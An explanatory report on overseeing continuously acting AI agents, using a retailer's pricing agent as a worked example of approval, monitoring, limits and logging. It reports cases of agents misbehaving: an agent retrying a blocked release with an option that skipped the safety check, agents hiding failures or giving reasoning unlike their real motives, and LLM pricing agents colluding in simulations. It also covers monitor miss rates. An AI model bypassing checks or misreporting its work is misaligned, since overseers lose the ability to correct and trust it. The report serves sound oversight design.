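# Human oversight of autonomous AI agents that act continuously, at scale and from a distance

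## What overseeing agents from a distance involves

An AI agent is a computer system that pursues a goal by taking actions itself, such as changing a price or placing an order. Human oversight of agents means noticing and correcting their errors. Organisations now run agents to process documents, answer customers and write software, some of them around the clock. The people responsible for the results often work somewhere else. They see a small fraction of what the agents do, much of it only after it has taken effect.

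Engineers faced a version of this problem in the 1970s, when they began to put computers between human operators and remote machines. Some of the vocabulary used today comes from that work.

### Agents and overseers

One way to tell an agent from other software is to check whether it works in a loop. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) describe a system that plans how to make progress on a task, acts with its available tools, observes the outcome and begins again. The loop lets the agent drop a strategy that fails and try another.

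Foster (2026) defines agents more strictly in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, writing that "a process executes a program; an agent pursues a goal". On his definition, an agent has a goal, a memory, a set of available actions and observations, and a component that works out what to do while the system is running. A script that undercuts the cheapest rival by one per cent is not an agent in this sense, however often it runs, because a programmer fixed the rule beforehand. Software told to clear the winter stock by March without losing money, and left to work out how, does qualify. Reid and colleagues use a broader definition that includes rule-based automation, because it too has a loop. Foster himself treats the difference as a continuum, with more of the behaviour determined at run time towards the agent end.

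An overseer is a person whose job is to notice and correct an agent's errors. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) describes the overseer as someone who typically has the authority to influence the system's operations or effects, and an employee who watches a dashboard but cannot halt or change anything is only a spectator. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, note that with many current agents the user and the overseer are the same person, who wants the task finished and must also judge each step. A company can give the two jobs to different people, but the overseers will then know less about the task's purpose.

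### A retailer with a pricing agent

Suppose a retailer uses an agent to set its prices. The retailer is the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, and the developer is the organisation that built it. The agent reprices each of the retailer's 50,000 products four times a day, making 200,000 price changes daily. If 0.1% of these changes are wrong, the agent makes 200 errors a day. That 0.1% is the base rate, the share of all actions that are wrong.

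Eight reviewers work in an office far from the shops and warehouses. Each can examine 100 price changes a day, so the team can review 800. It reserves 600 of those reviews for alerts, which are changes that monitoring software flagged as suspicious, and 200 for random checks of any changes, flagged or not. The 800 reviews cover 0.4% of the day's changes. These figures are invented for illustration, and a real retailer would have to measure its own.

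### Prior approval, live monitoring and after-the-fact review

Under prior approval, an agent cannot take an action until a person allows it, which is what people usually mean by a "human in the loop". Amazon has reportedly required senior engineers to sign off on AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level colleagues (The Straits Times, *Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI*). *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) defines this arrangement as one in which the process could not produce a decision without the person. By that definition, a mandatory signature counts even if it has become routine.

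An approval gate can stop an error before it does any harm, which matters most where the harm would be permanent, but only if the approver recognises the error. It is also slow. If each reviewer handled 100 price changes a day, the retailer would need 2,000 reviewers to approve every change. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) calls this control the strongest and the slowest, and warns that it degrades into rubber-stamping when the volume is high. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats approving every action as impossible once agents carry out long chains of steps. It recommends human decisions at defined points, which depend on how risky, reversible and sensitive the action is.

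While an action is on hold for approval, other actions may depend on it, and the facts may change. For example, a price that was reasonable at eight in the morning may not be by noon. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) proposes that only the dependent actions should wait, and that the system should check them against current data before they go ahead. The agent also has to ask for permission before it takes an irreversible step. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) describes asking afterwards as "notification rather than control".

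Live monitoring lets the agent act freely while people watch signals and can step in. Baum and Laux compare the person to a switch, because the process runs by default and the person can redirect it. Unlike a gate, live monitoring doesn't hold an action back when nobody responds. If the retailer's reviewers are all at lunch, a price change that needs approval waits, while one under live monitoring reaches customers. Live monitoring can therefore stop an error partway, say after a hundred bad prices instead of five thousand, but it prevents the error only if the watcher is quick enough to catch the first bad price. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* points out that the signals people watch have to separate bad actions from unusual ones. In pricing the two can look identical, since a sudden cut of 60% may be a mistake or a clearance sale that the retailer wants.

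After-the-fact review uses records of what the agent has done. It can find errors that no signal showed, and it gives reviewers time to compare cases and look for a common cause. As Baum and Laux note, it influences later behaviour, since the decision under review has already taken effect. How much this delay matters depends on what the retailer can undo. Restoring an old price takes seconds, but customers who ordered at the wrong price in the meantime already have order confirmations. *AI Agents Under EU Law* lists emails to third parties, financial transactions and changes to live databases among the irreversible actions. It argues that reviewing such actions afterwards is insufficient where their irreversibility would leave an unacceptable risk to health, safety or fundamental rights.

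The form of oversight depends on whether a person can act before the agent's action takes effect, not on how much time passes. A manager who releases a batch of prices after it has sat overnight is giving prior approval, while a reviewer who opens the log ten seconds after a price goes live is doing after-the-fact review.

An organisation can combine several forms of oversight in one system. Baum and Laux give the example of a car that changes lanes only when the driver confirms, picks routes that the driver can override, and brakes in an emergency faster than anyone could intervene. The driver may still be able to adjust the sensitivity of the brakes beforehand, and Baum and Laux count such advance limits as a further, "anticipatory" mode of control. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), a study of software developers, similarly found that participants gave instructions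 and set boundaries before handing over a task, as well as monitoring the work and reviewing the results. The retailer could also combine these methods by requiring approval for the deepest discounts, monitoring each repricing round live, and reviewing the log the next day.

Baum and Laux would reserve the term "human oversight" for people who stand outside a process and correct it, which excludes people who approve actions at a checkpoint. The *Singapore Consensus* includes approval checkpoints, and that wider usage is more practical for an organisation that has to divide a limited number of staff between all of these jobs.

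### What continuous action, scale and distance take away

Continuous action, scale and distance tend to occur together, but they don't have to, and each takes something different away from the overseer. A tax office that sends out a million letters once a year works at great scale but still has months to check them. A single machine that runs day and night in the next room acts continuously, but its overseer can walk over to look at it.

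An agent that acts continuously removes the pauses that people have with a chatbot, when they can read an answer and think before deciding what to do next. Foster observes that designers of computer interfaces have generally relied on such turn-taking, whereas a continuously running agent acts between one human observation and the next. By the time somebody notices a problem, the decisions behind it may be long past, and perhaps nobody was watching when the agent made them. The problem can also grow, because the agent's next actions build on the results of its last ones. A mistaken price in the morning changes the day's sales, and those sales are part of what the agent takes into account at midday. Reid and colleagues cite the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment backed by more than 30 countries, for the finding that agent failures pose distinctive risks because people have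 fewer opportunities to intervene.

Overseers cannot see every action when agents work at scale. At the retailer, nobody looks at 249 of every 250 price changes, and doubling the team would still leave 248 unreviewed. Foster concludes that the overseer's task becomes deciding which agents and which actions to look at. At the retailer, software makes most of that choice, since three quarters of the reviews go to changes it has flagged. The reviewers' understanding of the agent therefore depends on how well the software chooses, and the random checks exist partly to show what it misses. Beyond the actions themselves, Mitchell and colleagues describe a stream of plans, tool calls and written reasoning that an agent produces faster than people can meaningfully review it.

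An overseer working from a distance lacks direct knowledge of the setting. A shop manager who sets prices by hand knows that the rival across the road has closed, or that half of the last delivery arrived damaged. A reviewer in a remote office sees a product code, an old price, a new price and perhaps a line of explanation. If the agent wrote that line, it is weak evidence. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which agents concealed failures in their reports and gave reasoning that did not match what drove their actions. Remoteness depends on what the reviewer can find out more than on physical distance. A reviewer who sits above the shop but knows it only through the same screen is just as remote, while one who can telephone the manager is much less so.

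### From undersea robots to software agents

The engineering study of this problem began with machines controlled from a distance. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed how people control underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms from far away. The operator sees through a camera, often in murky water, so there are good reasons to let a computer on the machine handle short stretches of the work. In this arrangement, which engineers call supervisory control, the person sets the task, watches, and takes over or gives new instructions when necessary.

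The report is also the usual reference for the "levels of automation", a ten-step scale from a person doing everything to a computer acting without regard to the person. The middle of the scale matters most for oversight. In the wording that Baum and Laux quote, the computer at level 5 "executes that suggestion if the human approves", and at level 6 it "allows the human a restricted time to veto before automatic execution". Baum and Laux argue that the move from level 5 to level 6 changes the kind of oversight, from a gate to a switch, and doesn't just give the machine more authority. The lunch break at the retailer supports their view.

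Sheridan later divided the supervisor's work into five functions: planning, teaching the machine the plan, monitoring it, intervening, and learning from what happened. *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026) applies these functions to programmers who supervise coding agents. After intervening, the supervisor may return directly to teaching, as when a reviewer corrects one instruction, or may learn from what happened and make a new plan. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) offers a more recent scale, which sorts agents by the role left to the user. At the highest level, the user is an observer who can only read activity logs and press an emergency off switch.

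*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) explains why human supervisors are less able to step in than they seem. The paper concerns process plants, with examples from aircraft. Bainbridge observed that designers automate what they know how to automate and leave the operator to watch the system and take over when it goes wrong. Taking over requires skill, which decays without use, so an expert who has spent years watching may have become a novice. It also requires an up-to-date picture of the process. Operators who ran a plant by hand would come to the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing. An operator who must step in at once has no time to do this, and the situation is probably unusual and calls for more skill than average.

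People find it hard to stay attentive to a display on which little happens. Bainbridge also saw a logical problem with monitoring an automated system, and she called the task impossible. If people can fully specify a decision, a computer can make it faster than they can, taking more factors into account. Nobody can then check in real time that the computer is following its rules, so the operator can only judge at "some meta-level" whether the results are acceptable. But if the company automated the decision because human judgement was not good enough, the operator has no clear grounds for rejecting the result.

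She also noticed that automatic control can hide a fault by compensating for it until the trend is beyond control. A pricing agent could do the same. If a product's web page shows the wrong photograph and sales drop, the agent may keep lowering the price to hold sales steady, so the sales figures will look healthy while the margin disappears.

Some parts of her argument apply to AI agents better than others. Her remarks on the fine timing of manual control don't apply to pricing, where taking over means typing in a number. Her argument about checking at a meta-level does not depend on physical skill, and it applies to 200,000 price changes at least as well as to a chemical plant. Her remedies also carry over. She recommends that a system shut itself down without waiting for a person where stopping is simple and inexpensive. Where people must follow its decisions in detail, she recommends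 that it use methods and a speed they can follow, even if that makes it less efficient. Mitchell and colleagues apply her thesis to present-day agents, though they describe the evidence as still emerging, and a good part of what they cite concerns coding assistants and chatbots.

### Judging discretion as well as execution

Bainbridge's operator knew what the automatic system was supposed to do, and engineers could inspect and test its rules before the plant started up. Foster puts most earlier automation in the same category, including trading systems that carry out strategies analysts have defined. When an agent composes its course of action at run time, testers can examine the system that generates it, but they cannot review a complete list of the agent's actions in advance.

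Foster concedes that planning software has long composed its own sequences of actions, and that a program called Remote Agent did so for a spacecraft a quarter of a century ago. But he argues that engineers had to give such planners a formal model of the possible states and of what each action would do. Today's agents work out part of that model as they go, including what a tool does and whether a step is reversible. The difference is therefore one of degree, and the deployer has some control over it. Overseeing an agent that can only change prices within a narrow band is close to the older kind of supervisory control, while overseeing one that can also invent promotions and write to suppliers is much less like it.

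The change means that the overseer has to judge the agent's discretion as well as its execution. Checking execution means asking whether the agent correctly did what it set out to do, and a simple rule could catch an error such as a price of £4.99 instead of £49.90. Whether the agent should have set out to do it at all is a question of discretion, and often has no single right answer. Outcomes are an unreliable guide, because a sensible price can lose money when a rival does something unexpected. Foster suggests judging a decision by the information, time and resources available when the agent made it, so the reviewer needs to know what those were.

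Suppose a flood contaminates a city's tap water and the agent doubles the price of bottled water. The sales data are accurate, the arithmetic is correct and the new price serves the goal of a higher margin. A human pricing manager would probably have known without being told that the retailer did not want this. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) argues that people learn the deeper reasons behind a task through conversation and by growing up in the same society, but that somebody has to write those reasons down in advance for an agent, in a form that it can follow and a person can later inspect. If nobody at the retailer has done so, a reviewer who notices the price increase has no written standard to judge it by and has to decide what the company would have wanted.

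## Setting limits and choosing which actions need approval

Before the flood, the retailer could have made a rule that only a manager may approve a new price for drinking water. Such a rule doesn't require anyone to foresee a flood, and it gives the reviewer a written standard. But eight reviewers can't approve every new price for 50,000 products, so the retailer has to decide in advance which actions the agent may never take, which few need a person's approval, and what limits apply to the rest.

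### Sorting actions by risk

To sort the actions, the retailer first lists everything the agent can do, including things nobody intends it to do. If the agent's login to the product database also lets it delete products, deletion goes on the list. For each type of action, the retailer estimates how much harm an error could do, how easily someone could reverse it, how novel the action is, and how fast the agent can repeat it.

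It helps to judge the size of a harm separately from whether it can be reversed. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes how the AI developer graded harm from its coding agent, Claude Code, on a single scale from 0 to 10. Overwriting a scratch file scores 0, deleting rows from a live database scores 7, and leaking a company's entire source code scores 10. A single score works for comparing incidents, but a retailer choosing controls needs to know both how large a harm is and whether it can be undone. A wrong price on a best-seller is expensive but easy to correct, while an email cancelling a small order with a supplier costs little but can't be unsent.

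Novelty matters because an estimate of harm is only as reliable as the experience it is based on. The retailer knows roughly what happens when the price of a kettle drops by 5%, but has no idea what happens when the agent invents a new kind of promotion. Speed multiplies the effect of every other factor. A wrong price that loses £2 of margin an hour on one product is trivial, but the same mistake on 5,000 products loses £30,000 if nobody stops it for three hours.

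The retailer can use these estimates to sort each action by asking questions in a fixed order. If the agent doesn't need the action for its job, the retailer forbids it. If an error could do serious harm that nobody can undo, or if the action is too new to judge, a person approves the action beforehand. If people could reverse the errors but losses would mount before the next day's review, the agent may go ahead while people monitor it live. The agent may take the remaining actions freely, and reviewers check a random sample afterwards.

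| Action by the pricing agent | Reason | Group |
|---|---|---|
| Deleting a product, or editing its own limits | Setting prices requires neither | Forbidden |
| Repricing a protected product, emailing a supplier, starting a new type of promotion | Serious or irreversible harm, or no track record | Approved beforehand |
| Repricing a best-seller | Reversible, but expensive within hours | Allowed and monitored |
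| Changing a slow-selling product by a few per cent | Small, familiar and easy to reverse | Allowed and sampled |

The retailer can move actions between groups as it gains experience, but this takes more experience than people tend to expect. If managers approve 200 promotions of a new type and find no errors, the true error rate could plausibly be as high as 1.5%, even assuming they would have recognised an error. When the retailer adopts a new version of the agent, it should move some actions back to the stricter group, because the old record describes a different system.

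Claude Code's auto mode sorts actions mainly by whether they can be undone. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, actions that only read information go ahead without a check. So do edits to files inside the user's project, because programmers keep earlier versions and can restore them. Everything else, such as running a command or fetching a web page, goes to an automated reviewer first.

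### Hard and soft limits for the retailer

Most price changes fall into the two groups that need no approval, so the retailer has to bound them in another way. A hard limit blocks an action, and neither the agent nor the person at work can override it. A soft limit produces a warning that someone can override. Take a kettle that costs the retailer £30 and usually sells for £50. The limits might look like this, with figures invented as before:

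| Limit | Soft | Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Price floor | £36 | £30 |
| Price ceiling | £58 | £65 |
| Change in one day | 10% | 25% |
| Price changes per hour, all products | 52,000 | 60,000 |
| Protected products, such as drinking water and infant formula | None | No change without a manager's approval |

If the agent misplaces the decimal point and proposes £4.99, the hard floor blocks the price. The hourly cap allows one full repricing round of 50,000 changes but stops an agent stuck in a loop. If the list has 300 protected products and the agent proposes a new price for each once a week, managers have about 43 approvals a day, few enough to review properly. The eight reviewers keep their 800 reviews for alerts and random checks.

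The daily limit should compare each new price with the price at the start of the day. If the software compares it with the previous price instead, four increases of 25% can take the kettle from £50 to £122 in one day. Even with the right comparison, the kettle could reach £122 in four days if no other limit applied. The ceiling prevents this only if the retailer ties it to something the agent can't change, such as a reference price that a manager approved. A ceiling of "30% above last week's price" would rise with the agent's increases.

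The limits also have to apply to the final price the customer pays. An agent that may cut the kettle's price to £36 and issue a 20% voucher can sell it for £28.80, which is below cost, without breaking either rule. Anthropic dealt with a similar problem in Claude Code by having its automated reviewer treat a chain of commands as one action.

Hard limits should be built into the software that publishes prices, rather than written into the agent's instructions. An agent can misread an instruction, or find a way past it while trying to be helpful. In one case in Anthropic's incident log, a safety check stopped Claude Code from releasing some software, and the agent tried again with an option that skipped the check. If the publishing system rejects any price below a floor, and the agent cannot edit that floor, the agent has no such option.

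Claude Code has "hard denies", a category of actions that its automated reviewer is designed never to approve. These limits are not absolute, because the user can leave the automatic mode or run the command by hand, and the reviewer still has to identify an action as belonging to the category. The retailer's limits are easier to apply because they are numbers.

When a price breaks a hard limit, the publishing system could move it to the nearest permitted value or reject it. Rejecting it is safer because the last approved price stays in place, whereas raising the mistaken £4.99 to the floor would put the kettle on sale at £30, which is still wrong. Repeated rejections also mean that something is wrong with the agent or the limit. Claude Code stops and turns to the user after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, and the retailer could use a similar count to trigger its stop controls.

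Someone has to be responsible for these limits. Martin's summary of management advice on pricing algorithms includes naming an owner for the algorithm and setting and monitoring its "guardrails". If the owner is also the manager whose sales target the agent is meant to meet, they may soon loosen the hard limits.

### Setting the limits from past data

The retailer can set soft limits based on how many alerts its staff can review. The team can review 600 a day, which is 0.3% of the 200,000 daily price changes. If soft limits were the only source of alerts, the retailer could sort last year's price changes by size and set the limit so that only the largest 0.3% exceeded it. It should do this separately for each category, since a 40% cut is ordinary for strawberries at closing time but strange for a kettle.

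Hard limits depend on how much the retailer is willing to lose. Before switching a limit on, the retailer can test it on the past year's changes, counting the correct changes it would have blocked and the known errors it would have let through. A limit that would have blocked last year's clearance sale is too tight or needs a planned exception.

A weakness of the replay is that the record identifies only the errors that somebody found. Undetected errors look like normal prices and widen the range that the retailer treats as normal. If people set last year's prices, the record is also a poor guide to the mistakes an agent will make. New products have no price history, so the retailer could use limits from similar products and have a manager approve the first few prices.

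Tight limits have a drawback too, because an agent that may change a price only slightly will learn slowly what customers would pay. Cheung, Simchi-Levi and Wang (2017), in *Dynamic Pricing and Demand Learning with Limited Price Experimentation*, treat price changes as a way for a seller to learn how demand responds. The retailer might therefore accept a wider band on cheap, slow-selling goods, where a bad experiment costs little.

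### Why the total needs a limit of its own

Suppose a faulty data feed leads the agent to cut all 50,000 prices by 8%. No product reaches its 10% soft limit on daily change, and few will be near their floors. The number of changes is normal for one round, so the hourly cap doesn't block them. If the retailer sells £2 million of goods a day and customers buy the same quantities as before, the cuts cost it £160,000 a day.

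To block this, the retailer needs a limit on the combined effect of the changes. For each product whose price falls, the publishing system multiplies the reduction by the number of units usually sold in a day, and adds up the results:

total cuts = Σ (usual daily units × (price at start of day − new price))

A hard limit of £40,000 on this total, or 2% of daily sales, would stop the faulty round before customers saw it. Price rises need a separate total. Otherwise an 8% cut on half of the range and an 8% rise on the other half could cancel out and leave the total at zero. The total also has to cover the whole day, because four rounds of £39,000 would each fall below the limit.

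Citigroup had no hard limit of this kind in 2022, when one of its traders entered a vastly oversized basket of shares. For the retailer, a limit on the total also covers the errors that limits on single products are worst at catching, where each price looks reasonable and the error is visible only in the total.

### What people do when an agent asks for approval

Some actions need a person's approval, and most of the evidence on how people handle such requests comes from programmers. For a long time, Claude Code by default asked its users before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic reported in its first post on Claude Code's automatic mode that users accepted 93% of these requests, and by August 2026 it put the figure at 97%.

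A high approval rate doesn't prove that people have stopped reading the requests, because most of them were probably harmless. To find out, Anthropic had a research vendor run an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers worked on a coding task. Partway through, the vendor replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it, and the refusal rate was lower among those who had already answered many requests. The testers had less to lose than programmers working on their own projects. Even so, human approval is a poor last defence if people let through six out of seven obvious dangers.

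When Claude Code presents a plan for a whole task, users reject it 39% of the time, compared with 3% for requests to take a single action. Some rejections must reflect taste or a change of mind rather than danger, but the higher rate suggests that people do read the plans. The retailer could therefore ask a manager to approve a plan such as "cut winter coat prices by 10% a week until the end of February", and let the limits govern individual prices.

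Users also choose to give up approval. In February 2026 Anthropic published a study of how much freedom people give its agent. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new users let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions. Among users with 750 or more sessions, the share was over 40%, according to gu-log's *Anthropic Analyzed Millions of Claude Code Sessions* (2026). Interruptions, in which the user stops the agent while it is working, rose from 5% of turns to 9%.

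The most natural reading is that experienced users move from approving actions in advance to monitoring them live. But the rise in interruptions doesn't show that they watch more closely, because someone who approves every step can reject an action and has less need to interrupt. The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a repost of the study's text, adds that approval was the default setting, so part of the change may come from users adjusting the product to suit preferences they already had.

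### Automated reviewers

If people approve almost everything, a company can have a second AI model check each action before it runs. Anthropic's automated reviewer does this in two stages. A fast filter first gives a yes or no and leans towards blocking. If it flags an action, the same model then reasons about the same material before deciding.

The reviewer sees the user's requests and the agent's commands, but Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that the agent cannot persuade the reviewer to make a bad decision. A retailer could likewise remove the reasoning that its pricing agent attaches to a price before a reviewer sees it.

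In Anthropic's first tests, the fast filter alone blocked 8.5% of harmless actions. Adding the second stage cut this to 0.4% but raised the share of dangerous actions that got through from 6.6% to 17%. The test used only 52 dangerous actions, all real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted, so the true miss rate with both stages could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. The sample also leaves out dangerous actions that nobody noticed, because it came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it later.

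In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. A user who asks the agent to "clean up" some work has not agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. Similarly, an instruction to clear the winter stock by March doesn't authorise an 80% price cut in the first week of January.

In the experiment with paid testers, the automated reviewer did much better than people, blocking 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (89%), including 800 that a person had approved. People stopped only six that the reviewer had allowed, so adding the human check to the automated one would have raised the detection rate by about half a percentage point.

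Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in automatic mode. But users had chosen the mode themselves and a model did the grading, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports a miss rate of 81% in an outside test of 128 deliberately ambiguous cases.

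Cursor, which makes a code editor with built-in agents, has a similar reviewer. *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* (Gomes and McPeak) reports that it blocks about 4% of the actions it checks, and that about 7% of conversations involve at least one interruption of the user. Some business customers had earlier seen roughly 40% of actions blocked. These figures measure how often the reviewer blocks or interrupts work, but Gomes and McPeak don't report what share of dangerous actions it lets through.

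All of this evidence concerns coding, and all but the outside test comes from companies reporting on products they sell. Pricing is harder to review in one respect, because a wrong price looks like any other number, whereas a command that deletes a database looks dangerous. Even if the first test's rates held for the retailer, the reviewer would block about 800 correct price changes a day and let 34 of the 200 errors through. Anthropic's reviewer returns a blocked action to the agent, which looks for a safer route, so most of those 800 would not need a person. The retailer would still want the hard limits as well as the reviewer.

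### The dispute over mandatory approval

Anthropic argues in its autonomy study that regulations requiring people to approve every action would add friction without necessarily making anyone safer. Hembree (2026), in *Why Amazon Says Human-in-the-Loop AI Oversight Is Failing*, reports a similar view from a senior security engineer at Amazon, which has its own AI coding assistant. The engineer considers the approval model broken because people can't repeat the same check consistently.

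The opposing argument is that a person can prevent an irreversible action only at the approval step, and that the replacement for approval is also imperfect. Resilient Cyber's *The human in the loop illusion* points out that a 17% miss rate lets through roughly one in six dangerous actions. Wharton's *Governing AI Agents* recommends senior review of AI-assisted changes that affect revenue, legal compliance or customers.

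The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Anthropic still advises people to personally review high-stakes changes to live systems, and the experiment with paid testers is evidence against requiring approval for every action, not for a few important ones. The two sides still disagree about how many actions should count as important, and whether people will read those requests any more carefully.

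Amazon's experience in March 2026 is often used as the example for mandatory approval. Its shopping site had four serious incidents in one week, including a six-hour failure that kept customers from checking out or seeing prices. Rogelberg (2026), in *'Proceed with caution'*, relays the Financial Times report that Amazon responded by requiring sign-off from senior engineers. Commentators including Wharton treat this rule as fact, but Amazon says in its published reply that reports of new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools are false.

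*Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) cites internal documents, obtained by CNBC, in which a senior vice president promised "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the shop. NDTV, drawing on a Business Insider report, describes a 90-day programme covering about 335 systems. Amazon could have tightened reviews for everyone without making a special rule for AI, which would fit both the documents and the denial. Its cloud division confirms that it made peer review mandatory for access to live systems after a small disruption in December 2025, which Amazon blames on a role with misconfigured access.

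Accounts of the cause also differ. Amazon says that only one of the March incidents involved an AI tool and that none involved code written by AI. In that case, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that the tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki, and Amazon's systems let the mistake spread further than it should have. According to Roytburg, the Financial Times saw an earlier version of an internal document that listed AI-assisted changes as a factor, and someone later deleted the reference.

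If Amazon's account is right, senior sign-off might not have helped much, because a senior engineer would have caught the error only by knowing that the wiki page was out of date. A limit on how far one change could spread would have reduced the damage even if nobody noticed the bad advice. None of these accounts shows whether the extra reviews led to fewer outages.

### Whether human overrides improve prices

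A reviewer at the retailer can approve the agent's price, refuse it, or replace it with their own. Replacing it affects the agent's later decisions as well as the day's sales.

*Human-in-the-Loop Contextual Bandits for Short-Term Rental Dynamic Pricing* (2026) formalizes the problem for holiday lets. The algorithm recommends an action *a* in a situation *x*, and a person decides which action, *h*(*a*, *x*), reaches the market. This is the same as *a* if the person accepts the recommendation; otherwise, the algorithm has to learn from the result of a price it did not choose.

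Suppose the kettle sells 100 units a day at £50 and would sell 116 at £42. The agent recommends £42, a reviewer changes it to £50, and 100 kettles sell. If the retailer records those sales under the recommended price, the agent will conclude that cutting the price to £42 attracts no extra customers. The retailer can avoid this by storing both prices and matching the sales to the price customers saw.

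Even correct records can mislead the agent, because reviewers tend to override it when they know something it doesn't. If they raise prices whenever a nearby rival is closed, the data will show strong sales at high prices. The agent may infer that customers don't mind paying more, and then charge too much once the rival reopens. If reviewers briefly noted the reason for each override, the retailer could exclude those days from the data.

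Overrides can also improve the agent's data. An agent that has only tried £49 and £50 sees sales differ by about two kettles a day, which ordinary variation will hide. A reviewer who tries £42 gives it a much clearer signal. Maxime Cohen and three co-authors study this effect in "Human-in-the-Loop Dynamic Pricing", in which an algorithm recommends prices and a manager may accept or override them. CRA's *Human-in-the-loop dynamic pricing* (2026), a summary from the consulting firm where Cohen works, reports that the combination can outperform both the algorithm and the manager alone, provided that the manager's judgement differs enough from the algorithm's to give it new information and is not so biased that it cancels out the algorithm's advantage.

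In their analysis, the value of an override depends most on when it is made. Early overrides are valuable because they improve what the algorithm learns, and later ones are most valuable when they correct its mistakes. For the retailer, this supports letting experienced managers override freely in a new category's first weeks, and later asking them to override only when they can point to an error. The analysis doesn't show whether the retailer's own managers meet the condition.

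A company can test that directly. *Human Machine Interaction in Pricing*, a summary of research by Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues, describes two experiments covering more than 700,000 products at Zalando, a large online fashion retailer where algorithms set most prices and staff can override them. One experiment blocked staff's price changes on products where a profit-margin forecast indicated that the changes would do badly. A retailer could run a simpler version by letting a random half of its reviewers' overrides take effect, keeping the agent's price for the other half, and comparing the margins. It should leave out overrides that correct an obvious error, such as a £50 kettle priced at £4.99, and let those take effect every time.

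## Detecting errors in a continuous stream of actions

The retailer has to record the agent's prices, its reviewers' overrides and what customers bought, both to compare the overrides with the prices and to find errors that got past its limits. Tech Policy Press' *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale* argues that constraints work against predicted failures and that monitoring is for the rest. With 200,000 price changes a day, software has to do most of the searching, and how it should search depends on the kind of error.

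### What to record for each price change

A record should let someone reconstruct a decision months later without asking the agent. If the agent cuts the price of the £50 kettle, the record might contain:

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Inputs | Cost £30; 412 in stock; 96 sold yesterday; rival's price £46.99, collected at 07:52 |
| Old and new price | £50.00 and £47.50 |
| Rule or model version | Agent version 3.2; instructions dated 4 March; version 17 of the limits |
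| Permissions | No approval required; no soft limit exceeded |
| Result | Published at 08:01; 109 sold that day; two returned |

The retailer should store the inputs, not just a link to the feed that supplied them, because the feed will have changed by the time anyone looks. If the agent matched a rival's price that was already out of date, the time in the record will help to show it. Old data is a common weakness. The University of Sydney's *Woolworths' AI agent rambled about its 'mother'* (2026), on an Australian supermarket's shopping assistant, warns that weak links to live data can produce outdated prices.

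Version numbers in the log help reviewers trace errors that start suddenly. If wrong prices begin an hour after the developer updates the model, reviewers can check that update first. The log needs the results of the agent's decisions too, so software has to add each day's sales and refunds afterwards. It should also include prices that the publishing system rejected, and the agent should not be able to edit it.

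Storing all this is cheap. At 2 kilobytes a record, the retailer would collect 400 megabytes a day, or 146 gigabytes a year. If the agent is a language model and the retailer keeps everything it reads and writes, a record might take 50 kilobytes, or about 3.7 terabytes a year in total. At two pence per gigabyte a month, a year's records would still cost less than £100 a month to keep. The larger costs are paying engineers to connect the pricing, sales and refund systems, securing the records, which contain cost prices, and reading them.

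### Why a record may not explain a decision

The kettle's record shows that the agent cut the price after receiving a rival's price of £46.99, but not that the rival's price caused the cut. The agent might have cut the price anyway to clear stock. With a rule-based program, an engineer can point to the line of code responsible, but a language model combines all its inputs in a computation that nobody can read as a list of reasons.

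The retailer could ask the agent to explain itself, but the explanation may not match what the agent does. In *Faithful yet Collusive*, Lee and Park (2026) had nine language models set prices in simulated markets and write out their reasoning. In markets with three sellers, they noted which rivals each seller mentioned in its reasoning, then tested whether those rivals' past prices helped predict the seller's next price. In one representative run, sellers using GPT-5 wrote about all their rivals and reacted to all of them. Sellers using Claude Sonnet 4.5 also wrote about all their rivals, but the test found a reaction in only one of the six seller-rival pairs. The test can't detect a reaction to prices that barely move, so it may have missed some real reactions.

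A replay gives stronger evidence. The retailer runs the same version of the agent on the recorded inputs, but changes the rival's price from £46.99 to £52. If the agent still proposes £47.50, the rival's price probably wasn't the reason. Language models can give different answers to the same input, so the retailer should repeat each version of the test perhaps 50 times and compare the averages. The retailer can run replays only while the developer still offers the old model.

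In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) rewound a simulated market, replaced an agent's written plan with a sentence about avoiding a price war, and let the agent continue. The agent then set substantially higher prices. An agent's written plans can therefore influence its later actions, even if they don't give all its reasons.

### A single wrong price

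The limits on individual prices catch large mistakes such as a £4.99 kettle. To find smaller ones, the software has to compare the price with a fact that the agent didn't supply. Suppose the agent cuts the kettle to £46 to match a rival, but the rival's kettle is a smaller model. The 8% cut is within the soft limit and the price looks ordinary, but comparing the two product codes would reveal the error. The retailer could also check that a pack of 24 doesn't cost more per item than a pack of 12, and that the price on the website matches the one at the checkout.

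Where nobody has written a rule, a statistical test can measure how unusual a change is:

z = (change − average change) ÷ standard deviation

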